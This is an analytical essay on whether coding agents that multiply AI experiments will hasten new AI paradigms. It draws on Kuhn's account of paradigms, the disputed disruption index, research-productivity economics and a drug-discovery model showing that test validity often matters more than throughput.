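# Does Automating Experiments Accelerate Conceptual Breakthroughs in AI Research?

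## The claim that more experiments will bring new AI paradigms

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a change to an AI model will improve it, so they train a model with the change and measure the results. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps towards a stated goal, have taken over much of this work in the past two years. Researchers who use them can run many more experiments.

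Some forecasts infer that more experiments will bring the next AI paradigm sooner. A paradigm is the shared framework within which a field does its ordinary work; in AI, the word means a general way of building or training systems. The forecasts assume that higher experimental throughput (the number of experiments completed per unit of time or money) leads to more frequent conceptual breakthroughs (results that change which questions, methods or explanations a field works with). The two may or may not rise together. Drug discovery, genomics and materials science have all had large increases in throughput, so their histories can help test this assumption.

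### From an idea to a large model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers use further examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers to adapt the network to follow instructions or work through a task. Experiments on either stage use research compute, the computing power available for experiments rather than for serving users.

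A researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it were adjusted in smaller steps towards the end of training. She writes the code, then trains one small model that way and another by the old method on the same data, as a baseline. If the new model makes fewer errors on text that neither was trained on, she repeats the comparison with larger models. If the new method still does better, her company may use it in its next big training run.

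*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, watch for crashes and look for bugs. The jobs overlap in practice, but the division matters here because coding agents took over the engineers' tasks first.

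A program can do most of the work of testing an idea once someone has supplied it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one that takes an idea in ordinary language, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. Its builders decide in advance on the research problem, a working codebase, the training and evaluation data and a measure of success.

A smaller version drew wide attention in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a setup called autoresearch. As *Vibe research* (2026) describes it, an agent edits a single training file, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher's autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days*. *Vibe research*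 treats the setup as a real change in how people work, but compares its output to an automated search for good settings. One of the edits the agent kept teaches nothing about language models, because it changed the random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes a program's "random" choices) from 42 to 137.

Work on the largest models follows a similar loop but costs far more. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes how researchers take a system that performs well, enlarge some aspect of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix and enlarge it again. He attributes most of the field's progress to this loop, but says that occasionally someone has an idea that makes the process much more efficient. His examples are the transformer, the 2017 network design that modern language models are based on, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses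 only some of its parts for any given input.

### Four premises

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, include "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that AI systems are getting better at producing. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates when the next paradigm will arrive. It starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the middle estimate for an advance of the same size is nine more years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the middle estimate is sixteen years.

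The essay also gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and the same chance of one the size of deep learning within five. These figures fit a formula in which a paradigm that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, that chance is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance within three years. Alexander then argues that the wait will probably be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and will grow faster "once AIs themselves can contribute".

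Contribute what, though? An AI system might contribute labour, and so more experiments, or it might contribute ideas. If the acceleration is to come from experiments, the argument needs four premises:

1. Coding agents greatly raise the number of experiments.
2. The number of experiments is what limits discovery.
3. Conceptual breakthroughs rise along with incremental results, the improvements that researchers find within an accepted framework.
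4. Experiments cheap enough to run in bulk show what will work in the largest models.

The claim about coding agents is well supported. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher reached its highest level on record in mid-August 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift of work to AI. But a count of experiments doesn't measure how many were worth running. Karpathy's loop, for example, would have scored the change of random seed as a success.

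It is less clear whether the number of experiments limits discovery, partly because a shortage of either labour or research compute can limit that number. Agents relieve the shortage of labour but do nothing directly about compute, and once code is easy to write, experiments may simply wait longer for processors. The researchers whom Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments and the time that experiments take to run among the likely bottlenecks. They also listed better experimental design and the removal of subtle bugs as possible gains. When fewer experiments fail because of bugs, researchers get more usable results from the same compute.

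Even if the number of experiments rises tenfold, something else may still limit the pace of discovery. Toner and colleagues illustrate this with Amdahl's law, a computer science principle about speeding up one part of a process. If the automated part used to take a share *p* of the total time and now runs *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding and running experiments take 60% of a project's time, even agents that cut that time to zero would make the project only two and a half times faster, because the other 40% remains. In the workshop report's version of the model, the part that stays slow includes coming up with whole new research programmes.

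Alexander's essay contains another reason for doubt, although he uses it to make a different point. He expects the leading companies to avoid new paradigms as long as scaling up current models keeps working. If it stops working, he expects them to turn to proposals "they already have lying around". If he is right, the next paradigm is held back at least partly by companies' reluctance to bet on it, and more experiments within the current paradigm would not change that.

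The claim depends most on the premise that breakthroughs increase along with incremental results. If each experiment has the same small chance *q* of leading to a breakthrough, then *N* experiments yield *Nq* breakthroughs on average, and doubling *N* doubles the yield. But an agent instructed to lower an error score will mostly try changes close to its existing code, where small improvements are common and new frameworks are rare, so the experiments that automation adds are not a random sample of all possible experiments. For those added experiments, *q* may be close to zero, and the field could then produce ten times as many incremental results with hardly any change in the rate of breakthroughs.

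Studies of automation in other sciences give this worry some support. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, observe that methods for automated experimental design search a predefined space of manipulations, whereas a new line of research often begins with a manipulation outside that space. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) offers a hint of the same problem in AI research. In its attempt to teach models to generate better research ideas, the average score rose, but the best score, which matters more for discovery, did not.

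The claim has some support, because more experiments produce more surprises, and some breakthroughs start from a surprise. Musslick and colleagues give the example of Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin after noticing that bacteria were dying around mould that had contaminated one of his dishes. A laboratory with a thousand times as many dishes would have more contaminated ones, but someone would still need to look at them. A system that keeps only the changes that improve a score, as Karpathy's does, discards surprising results that don't improve it. The claim may therefore hold for only some ways of automating experiments.

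The last premise concerns proxy experiments, which are small training runs that researchers use to predict the results of large ones. Their usefulness depends on their predictive validity, meaning how closely they rank ideas in the same order as the outcome that matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and may learn to do it better. But the transformer gives large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low, so a company that had screened network designs only on tiny models would have underrated this breakthrough. Forethought's interviews also record cases of new algorithms that work at large scale but not at small scale.

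If proxy experiments fail, researchers can also run fewer experiments, because they have to pay for large runs and can afford only a few. Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which useful experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, they write, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not set off an "intelligence explosion", their term for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months.

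### When AI supplies the ideas

An AI system could also hasten a new paradigm by coming up with the idea itself. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy at the top. The four premises concern automating the first two. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers future systems that would handle the whole research process, from formulating research questions to refining the finished model.

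Expectations of what AI can automate have moved from engineering towards research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In Epoch AI's 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all the researchers concentrated on engineering tasks such as implementation and debugging. By 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues cited an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Making such predictions is one part of research taste. But choosing between two ideas is much easier than coming up with one, and *Continually self-improving AI* names generating effective ideas as the key bottleneck. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, which it calls the "Abstraction Barrier". It hypothesizes that systems that learn mainly from human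 writing may stay within the concepts humans already have.

Automating the generation of ideas could bring breakthroughs even if running more experiments does not. A system with excellent research taste might reach a new paradigm with fewer experiments than people run today. If another science ran ten thousand times more tests and gained few new concepts, that would weaken the argument that more experiments bring breakthroughs, but it would barely affect the argument for automating ideas.

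The two kinds of automation are not completely separate, because ideas need testing. *You can't skip exploration* argues that even an imaginary researcher who reasoned better than anyone alive and knew as much as everyone else combined would still have to run experiments, though they would choose better ones. A shortage of research compute or misleading proxy experiments would therefore slow both kinds of automation. Evidence from other fields that cheap tests pick the wrong candidates is as relevant to AI-generated ideas as to human ones.

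Running many experiments could also lead to a new paradigm indirectly, by helping to build AI systems that are better at inventing, even if none of the experiments produced one directly. Clark wrote in May 2026 that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but added that it might not need to, because incremental work could be enough for AI systems to build their successors. He also sees early signs that such systems may become creative.

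### Why drugs, genomes and materials

In drug discovery, genomics and materials science, machines greatly increased the number of tests while people mostly still chose the questions, which is close to the situation the four premises describe. Drug companies adopted high-throughput screening, the automated testing of many compounds against a biological target or cell. In genomics, the cost of reading DNA fell sharply. More recently, materials scientists have built laboratories where robots make and measure samples with little human help.

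Some of the machines went further and used the results of their experiments to form new hypotheses to test. Musslick and colleagues describe Adam, a robot that identified the yeast genes that encode certain enzymes, and its successor Eve, which found that triclosan, an ingredient of toothpaste, may help against malaria. A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, proposes and synthesises inorganic powders. Musslick and colleagues note that all of these systems worked within a range of experiments and models set by human researchers. Drug discovery and genomics have the further advantage that their automation is decades old, so breakthroughs have had time to appear.

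The match with AI research is imperfect. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. In those two fields, generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on problems open for decades. AI research falls in between. Testing a small model takes minutes, but the training run that shows whether an idea works at the frontier can take three months or more.

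We also can't know how many drugs the pharmaceutical industry would have found without screening robots. This matters especially when a field gets harder over time. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite drug development as one of several fields where steady progress has required substantially more research labour, because the easy discoveries came first. If output stayed flat after throughput rose, the extra tests may have achieved little, or they may have prevented a decline.

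While screening and sequencing grew cheaper, computers also improved and biologists learned more about disease. Either change could have contributed to the results or hidden the effect of higher throughput. AI research has the same problem. Compute and software advanced together, as Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge, so an estimate of the gains from better software may include gains from bigger computers. The history of a single discovery can sometimes separate such causes, which yearly totals of drugs or materials cannot do. For example, if a drug was delayed ten years because no one understood the disease, and the screen then took two weeks, a faster screen would have saved at most two weeks.

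## How a breakthrough is told from an incremental result

To check whether screening robots or cheap sequencing led to conceptual breakthroughs, we need a way to recognise one. In everyday use, the word covers almost any large advance. By that standard, more experiments are almost certain to produce more breakthroughs, so the claim that they do is nearly trivial.

### Normal and revolutionary science

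The usual starting point is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that a mature science alternates between two phases. In normal science, researchers use shared theories, instruments and values to solve puzzles. Like someone doing a crossword, they expect the puzzle to have an answer of a familiar kind, and solutions build up steadily. They ignore or explain away results that don't fit, if they can. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, the field loses confidence in its framework and may replace it. Kuhn called the replacement a scientific revolution.

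A revolution in Kuhn's sense revises what the field believed, and may even leave some phenomena that the old theory explained unexplained for a while. Solving more puzzles, or solving them faster, therefore doesn't amount to a revolution. Experiments still play an indirect part in Kuhn's account, because ordinary puzzle-solving is how a field comes across its anomalies, and a field that runs more experiments may come across them sooner. But Kuhn held that no rule fixes how serious an anomaly is, or compels scientists to give up a framework because of it.

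Whole revolutions are too rare to count over a few decades of automation. Kuhn also used "paradigm" in a narrower sense that suits single results better. It meant an admired piece of work that others copy, which suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them and sets the standard for judging solutions. Adapting that idea, a result is a conceptual breakthrough if it changes at least one of the following for a field:

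- **Questions.** Researchers work on problems that they could not have stated before, or had no reason to pursue.
- **Methods.** They go about their problems in a different way, and don't merely do the old thing faster or more accurately.
- **Explanations.** They account for the facts by causes or principles that the earlier account lacked.

Any other improvement is an incremental result, however large. This definition of a breakthrough covers more than Kuhn's revolutions, because it doesn't require a crisis or require the field to abandon anything. It is still narrower than common usage. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) quotes an earlier finding that most scientific breakthroughs start from an existing question and agree with the current literature, and some of those would count here as incremental.

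The change must also have happened. A brilliant proposal that nobody takes up doesn't qualify, so it often takes years to tell whether a result is a breakthrough.

### What the definition leaves out

A result can improve performance greatly and still meet none of the three criteria. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them on low ground. Farr blamed bad air collecting there, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted very well which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit, but it could not have identified a waterborne microorganism as the cause, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

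A surprising result is not enough for a breakthrough either. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and found none. As Djajadikerta recounts, many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to cancel the expected effect. The change of explanation came later from Einstein, whose special relativity made the ether unnecessary. At first, his theory explained the known data about as well as Lorentz's did.

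A new instrument counts as a breakthrough only once it changes what researchers ask or how they work. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, but doctors took almost two more centuries to accept that bacteria cause disease. Sales are an even less reliable sign of a breakthrough than a new instrument. Atorvastatin, sold as Lipitor, was for years the best-selling drug in the world, but it lowered cholesterol by the same mechanism as several statins already on the market.

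### Four hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, reached roughly the accuracy of laboratory measurements for many proteins in 2020. It clearly fails on explanation, since it predicts the final shape without showing how the chain folds. It also did not raise a new question, since the problem was decades old and researchers had held a regular contest on it since 1994. AlphaFold does pass on methods, at least in structural biology, where a researcher can now start with a predicted structure and use experiments to check or refine it. It is therefore a conceptual breakthrough of a limited kind, though for a biologist who only looks up the structures, it is closer to a very good instrument.

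CRISPR gene editing uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. Earlier tools could also cut at chosen places, but each new target needed a newly engineered protein. CRISPR reduced the effort enough for laboratories to disable thousands of genes one at a time and see which of them mattered to a cell. It therefore counts as a breakthrough for the questions it opened as well as for its method, though when it was invented there was some truth in calling it an easier way to do the same thing. Biologists also gained a new explanation, but from the natural CRISPR system rather than the editing tool. They learned that bacteria keep a genetic record of past viral infections and use it to defend themselves.

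The transformer is harder to classify. Its inventors wanted better machine translation, and it beat the best earlier systems by a couple of points on that field's standard score. A reviewer in 2017 could fairly have called it incremental. It offered no new explanation, but it has since replaced the older network designs for language, and researchers have taken it up for images and proteins. That satisfies the methods criterion for language modelling. The case is weaker for deep learning as a whole, because transformers are still neural networks that learn by repeated small adjustments to reduce their errors. Alexander's essay gives separate waiting times for an advance the size of the transformer and one the size of deep learning, which implies that the classification depends on how broadly one defines the field.

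In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably with scale. They found that a model's prediction error falls as a power law as the model grows, provided that data and computing power grow enough to keep up. The exponent they measured was about 0.076, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. The work introduced no new system and improved no score. It still passes the test on questions, because developers began to ask how best to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. It also passes on methods, because they could plan a huge training run from a series of small ones. It hardly passes on explanation, because the regularity itself still needs explaining.

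This last case favours the throughput claim. The curve appears only after someone has trained many models of different sizes, so a large number of similar experiments did lead to a conceptual breakthrough. But the researchers had varied scale on purpose and looked for a law connecting the results. A program that kept only the best model from the same runs would have discarded the results needed to find that law.

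### The CD index

Judging results one by one is slow and open to bias, so researchers have tried to use citations to distinguish breakthroughs from incremental results across large numbers of papers. The best-known measure is the CD (consolidating/disruptive) index, also called the disruption index. A paper has presumably made its predecessors less relevant if later authors cite it without them, and has presumably built on them if later authors cite both.

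For a given paper, let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The score runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive), and analysts usually compute it five years after publication. If six later papers cite the paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and one of its references, and two cite one of its references but not the paper, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

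*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the index with Nobel-winning papers. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced a rival model, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, and David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses with RNA genomes scores −0.55. All three are breakthroughs by the definition above. Kohn and Sham's method became a standard way to compute the properties of materials. Baltimore's work helped show that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA, when most biologists had assumed it passed only from DNA to RNA. The index measures whether a paper displaced the work it cites, but a paper can change a field's methods or explanations without doing that.

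Park and colleagues' main finding was that the average score fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Scores for patents fell similarly from 1980. In titles, words such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to words such as "improve" and "enhance". The ratio of distinct words to total words also fell, though it tends to fall as any body of text grows.

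They found that the yearly number of papers grew enormously while the number with very high scores stayed nearly constant. If the scores are right, science as a whole has produced many more incremental results but about the same number of breakthroughs each year, as sceptics of the throughput claim would expect.

### Missing references

Missing data can make the scores wrong. If a database lacks the example paper's reference list, *B* and *R* become zero, because the database can't show that later papers cite those references. All eight papers that cite the example paper then count towards *F*, and its score rises from 0.4 to 8/8 = 1.

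Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that entries with missing references account for most of the decline. A bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents out of the original study's charts of the distribution, though not out of its averages. All of them had a score of exactly 1. Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Entries with missing references make up a shrinking share of the databases, so the average score falls even if science stays the same. When they left out everything that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

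In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk reply that the critics relied on a poor dataset. The critics had checked papers from SciSciNet, an open database, because the original study used Web of Science, which is not open. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries that Park, Leahey and Funk could match to other databases were non-research items, including obituaries, book reviews and the Captain Underpants children's books. They also object to discarding every work without references, since some founding papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, cite nothing.

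Their most important answer is that a statistically significant decline of 0.082 remains between 1945 and 2010 when they add the critics' own correction for missing references to their model of the Web of Science data. They say this is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. It is only around a fifth of the raw falls they first reported for the social and physical sciences. The comparison is inexact because the model also adjusts for changes in citing habits, but most of the original drop disappears even in their own analysis.

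*Nature* published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026. The critique's title was by then softer than before, with artefacts described as something that "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, stressed that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) judge that the exchange has not settled the matter, and they partly blame the original study's use of data that its authors could not share.

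*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes a separate problem caused by longer reference lists. If 30 more papers in the worked example cite the earlier work because authors now cite more of everything, the score falls to 4/40 = 0.1, though nobody uses the paper any differently. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) likewise attributes the measured decline to growth in *R*. Park and colleagues respond that a version of the index without *R* also declines, but stays flat when citations are shuffled at random.

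Larrègue and Gingras would reject the index even if the data were perfect, because people cite for many reasons and a formula can't recover them. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. They also recomputed national figures from a 2026 study that used the index, and found that 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria had a positive score, compared with 26.9% from China. These differences may reflect the referencing habits of small or underfunded research systems, and nobody takes them as a ranking of scientific originality.

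The number of highly disruptive papers has stayed flat, but this is weak evidence about automation. Papers with missing references get the highest disruption scores, so the count is especially vulnerable to the disputed errors.

### Productivity and turnover

Economists avoid citations by measuring output directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. Rearranged, this gives

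research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell as research effort rose across a range of industries, products and firms. In its best-known case, the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher had therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

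Research productivity cannot separate breakthroughs from incremental results, because it is calculated from a growth rate that combines the two. Suppose two industries each have 1,000 researchers and improve by 10% a year, one through hundreds of refinements and the other through a new principle of operation. Their research productivity is identical. A discovery that changes no measured quantity does not affect it, so special relativity would have had no effect for years. The chip figures do illustrate, though, how steady output can hide a problem that keeps getting harder.

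*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) gives a more specific reason for doubt. It compared fields by the number of papers published each year. In large fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that already had many, and the order of the 50 most-cited papers hardly changed from one year to the next. New papers seldom became highly cited, and those that did rarely gained attention gradually. Chu and Evans suspect that when too many papers are published, readers have too little attention for unfamiliar ideas and fall back on well-known work.

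If that is the mechanism, automation could make it harder for new ideas to catch on even as it makes them easier to test. But fields also grow as they age, and a young field may settle on good foundations first and then attract researchers because of them. Chu and Evans say in their supplementary information that they cannot rule this out. Part of their evidence also relies on disruption scores, and a stable list of famous papers reflects attention, which is only loosely connected to how fast concepts change.

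Tools may be an exception. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, suggests that a technique can still spread quickly if a small laboratory can verify that it works, citing CRISPR and deep learning as examples. AI researchers can often run such a check in an afternoon, so a breakthrough in methods may spread more easily in their crowded field than a breakthrough in explanations.

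### Yardsticks for drugs, biology and materials

None of these general measures is adequate for comparing the three fields with AI research. The fields also have more concrete measures, each biased in a known direction.

In drug discovery, the best available count of breakthroughs is the number of first-in-class drugs, which act through a mechanism no earlier approved drug used. Regulators date approvals exactly, and the category excludes the many near-copies of successful medicines. But a drug is counted only after years of trials that a company chose to pay for, so a low count may result from high costs or failed trials even when the underlying science was good. The count also includes drugs whose mechanism biologists had understood for decades, and omits new explanations of disease that have not yet led to a drug.

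For genomics, the closest equivalent is the discovery of new biological mechanisms, such as the bacterial defence behind CRISPR. Nobody keeps an official list of these discoveries, so counts have to rely on textbooks, reviews and prizes. These sources favour discoveries with a clear story and a few identifiable discoverers over knowledge that large consortia assemble piece by piece. They also lag behind the discoveries themselves. Park and colleagues note that the gap between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has lengthened, so a count based on prizes will miss many recent mechanisms and make the years of cheap sequencing look less productive than they were.

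Materials scientists can count new classes of material, such as the copper-oxide superconductors discovered in 1986, rather than new compounds. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023, but Djajadikerta notes that the vast majority were substitutions within known structure types, such as one element swapped for its neighbour in the periodic table. The boundaries between classes are partly conventional, however, and using finer classes increases the number of breakthroughs counted from the same discoveries. Researchers also tend to recognise a class only after one of its members has proved useful or strange, so they may miss breakthroughs among the newest materials, including any that a robotic laboratory made last year.

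## When a better test is worth more than more tests

Robots and coding agents let researchers test more compounds, materials or ideas for training a model. How much that helps depends on the predictive validity of the test. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a mathematical model of how throughput and validity combine, to explain why drug research had become less productive while screening became much more efficient. They found that using a slightly better test often helps more than running ten times as many tests.

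### How the model works

Each candidate has two scores. The test score, *Y*, comes from a cheap test, such as one that measures how strongly a compound binds to a protein. The true score, *R*, is how well the candidate would do on the final outcome, such as a clinical trial. Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the pool of candidates. Scannell and Bosley use the correlation between the two scores, ρ, to measure predictive validity. The test ranks candidates exactly as the final outcome would when ρ = 1, and does no better than random selection when ρ = 0.

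Researchers carry forward every candidate whose test score reaches a threshold *y*. A candidate counts as good if its true score reaches another threshold, *r*. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the selected candidates that are good:

PPV = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

A candidate with test score *t* has an expected true score of ρ*t*, and its actual true score varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Its chance of being good is therefore

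Φ((ρ*t* − *r*) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. Averaging this chance over all the selected candidates gives the PPV.

Higher throughput helps because it permits a stricter threshold. Suppose a company can afford to take ten compounds into clinical trials. If it screens 1,000, it has to accept the best 1 in 100, which puts the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If it screens 10,000, it can accept only the best 1 in 1,000, and the threshold rises to about 3.1. The ten chosen compounds then have higher test scores, but their true scores rise by only a fraction ρ of that increase. Each tenfold increase in screening raises the threshold by less than the one before.

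The table gives the PPV for a pool in which 1% of candidates are good.

| Candidates accepted | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 100 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 14% | 23% |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 21% | 35% |
| Best 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 28% | 46% |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | 35% | 57% |

If a laboratory accepts the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 candidates on a test with ρ = 0.4, 21% of its choices will be good. Screening ten times as many candidates would raise that share to 28%, and a hundred times as many would raise it to 35%. Improving the test to ρ = 0.5 would also raise it to 35%, with no extra screening. With a very poor test, at ρ = 0.1, even ten thousand times the throughput would barely raise the share.

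Improving the test doesn't always help more than running more tests. A laboratory that starts by accepting the best 1 in 100 gains slightly more from ten times the throughput (9% to 14%) than from the same improvement in the test (9% to 13%). Scannell and Bosley claim that over much of the range they examined, a rise of 0.1 in ρ improves the PPV more than a tenfold increase in throughput, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold one. They often, though not always, got similar results with distributions other than the normal.

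### Why validity gets less attention than throughput

In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues estimate that, for the whole process leading up to the first human trials, the difference between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug candidate. Yet they point out that a team would need hundreds of candidates to tell the two correlations apart with confidence. Most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in a correlation as noise, but a tenfold increase in throughput as a big change.

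A company can rarely measure ρ directly, because it tests in people only the compounds that passed its earlier tests and never learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked. But it can easily count the compounds it screens per week and report that number to managers. Scannell and colleagues suspect that this difference sometimes led the industry to accept less valid tests in order to screen more compounds. Their clearest example is the search for antibacterial drugs. Screens of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated targets around 2000. That comparison can't show whether the later tests were worse or the easiest antibiotics had already been found. Still, Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, call the collapse of validity the core problem behind the rising cost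 of new drugs.

### Several tests in a row

Drug companies usually put candidates through a series of tests, but Scannell and Bosley found that one good test can beat several mediocre ones. In their comparison, a candidate counted as good if its true score was in the top 10%, and each test passed candidates that scored in the top 10% of the original pool. A single test whose scores correlated with the true score at ρ = 0.9 required 14 candidates for each success, while two tests at 0.7 required 33 and three at 0.6 required 70. The single test also had the highest positive predictive value (PPV), the share of passing candidates that were good.

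With four tests in a row, a process at ρ = 0.9 screens about 22 candidates for each success, and 91% of the candidates that pass all four are good. At ρ = 0.3 it screens about 739, and only 48% of those that pass are good.

The gap between 22 and 739 overstates the effect of validity alone, because Scannell and Bosley changed all the correlations together. In the first process, each test has a correlation of 0.9 with both the true outcome and the other tests, so a candidate that passes one will probably pass the rest. In the second, the tests mostly disagree with each other, and few candidates pass all four. This disagreement can also help, because tests that make different mistakes can compensate for one another's errors. Adding a test can even lower the PPV if the new test correlates strongly with an earlier one but only weakly with the true outcome. Agreement among several tests is therefore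 weak evidence that any of them is valid.

### The best of *N* candidates

The arithmetic is simpler when researchers back only the top scorer. If they test *N* candidates and choose the one with the highest test score, then

expected true score of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws.

The expected maximum has no simple exact formula. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for samples of up to 100 million: (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴. It comes to 3.86 for 10,000 candidates and 4.87 for 1,000,000.

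At ρ = 0.4, the winner among 10,000 candidates has an expected true score of 0.4 × 3.86, or about 1.54. Testing a million candidates raises this to about 1.95. Improving the test to ρ = 0.5 with only 10,000 candidates raises it to about 1.93, almost the same gain as testing 990,000 more candidates.

Extra candidates add so little because the maximum of *N* normal draws grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *N*), a standard result that Ma and Tian (2025) refine. To double that maximum, researchers would have to raise *N* to about its fourth power, from ten thousand candidates to about ten thousand trillion. Doubling ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 also doubles the winner's expected true score.

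More tests also turn up bigger flukes. On average, the winner among 10,000 candidates looks 3.86 standard deviations better than the mean but is really only 1.54 better, an overestimate of 2.32. With a million candidates, the average overestimate grows to 2.92. A laboratory that judges its progress by its winners' test scores will therefore overestimate what the extra throughput has achieved.

### When more tests win

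If the test is already very good, there is little room to improve it. At ρ = 0.9, the best of 10,000 candidates has an expected true score of 3.47. A perfect test would raise that only to 3.86, while testing a million candidates at ρ = 0.9 would raise it to 4.38.

Throughput is especially valuable when a good test has to find very rare successes. Suppose only 1 candidate in 100,000 is good and the laboratory accepts the top-scoring 1 in 10,000. It then accepts ten times as many candidates as there are good ones, so at least nine in ten of its choices are bad even with a perfect test. A test at ρ = 0.9 gives a PPV of about 7%. With a hundred times the throughput, the laboratory can accept only the top-scoring 1 in 1,000,000, and the PPV rises to about 65%.

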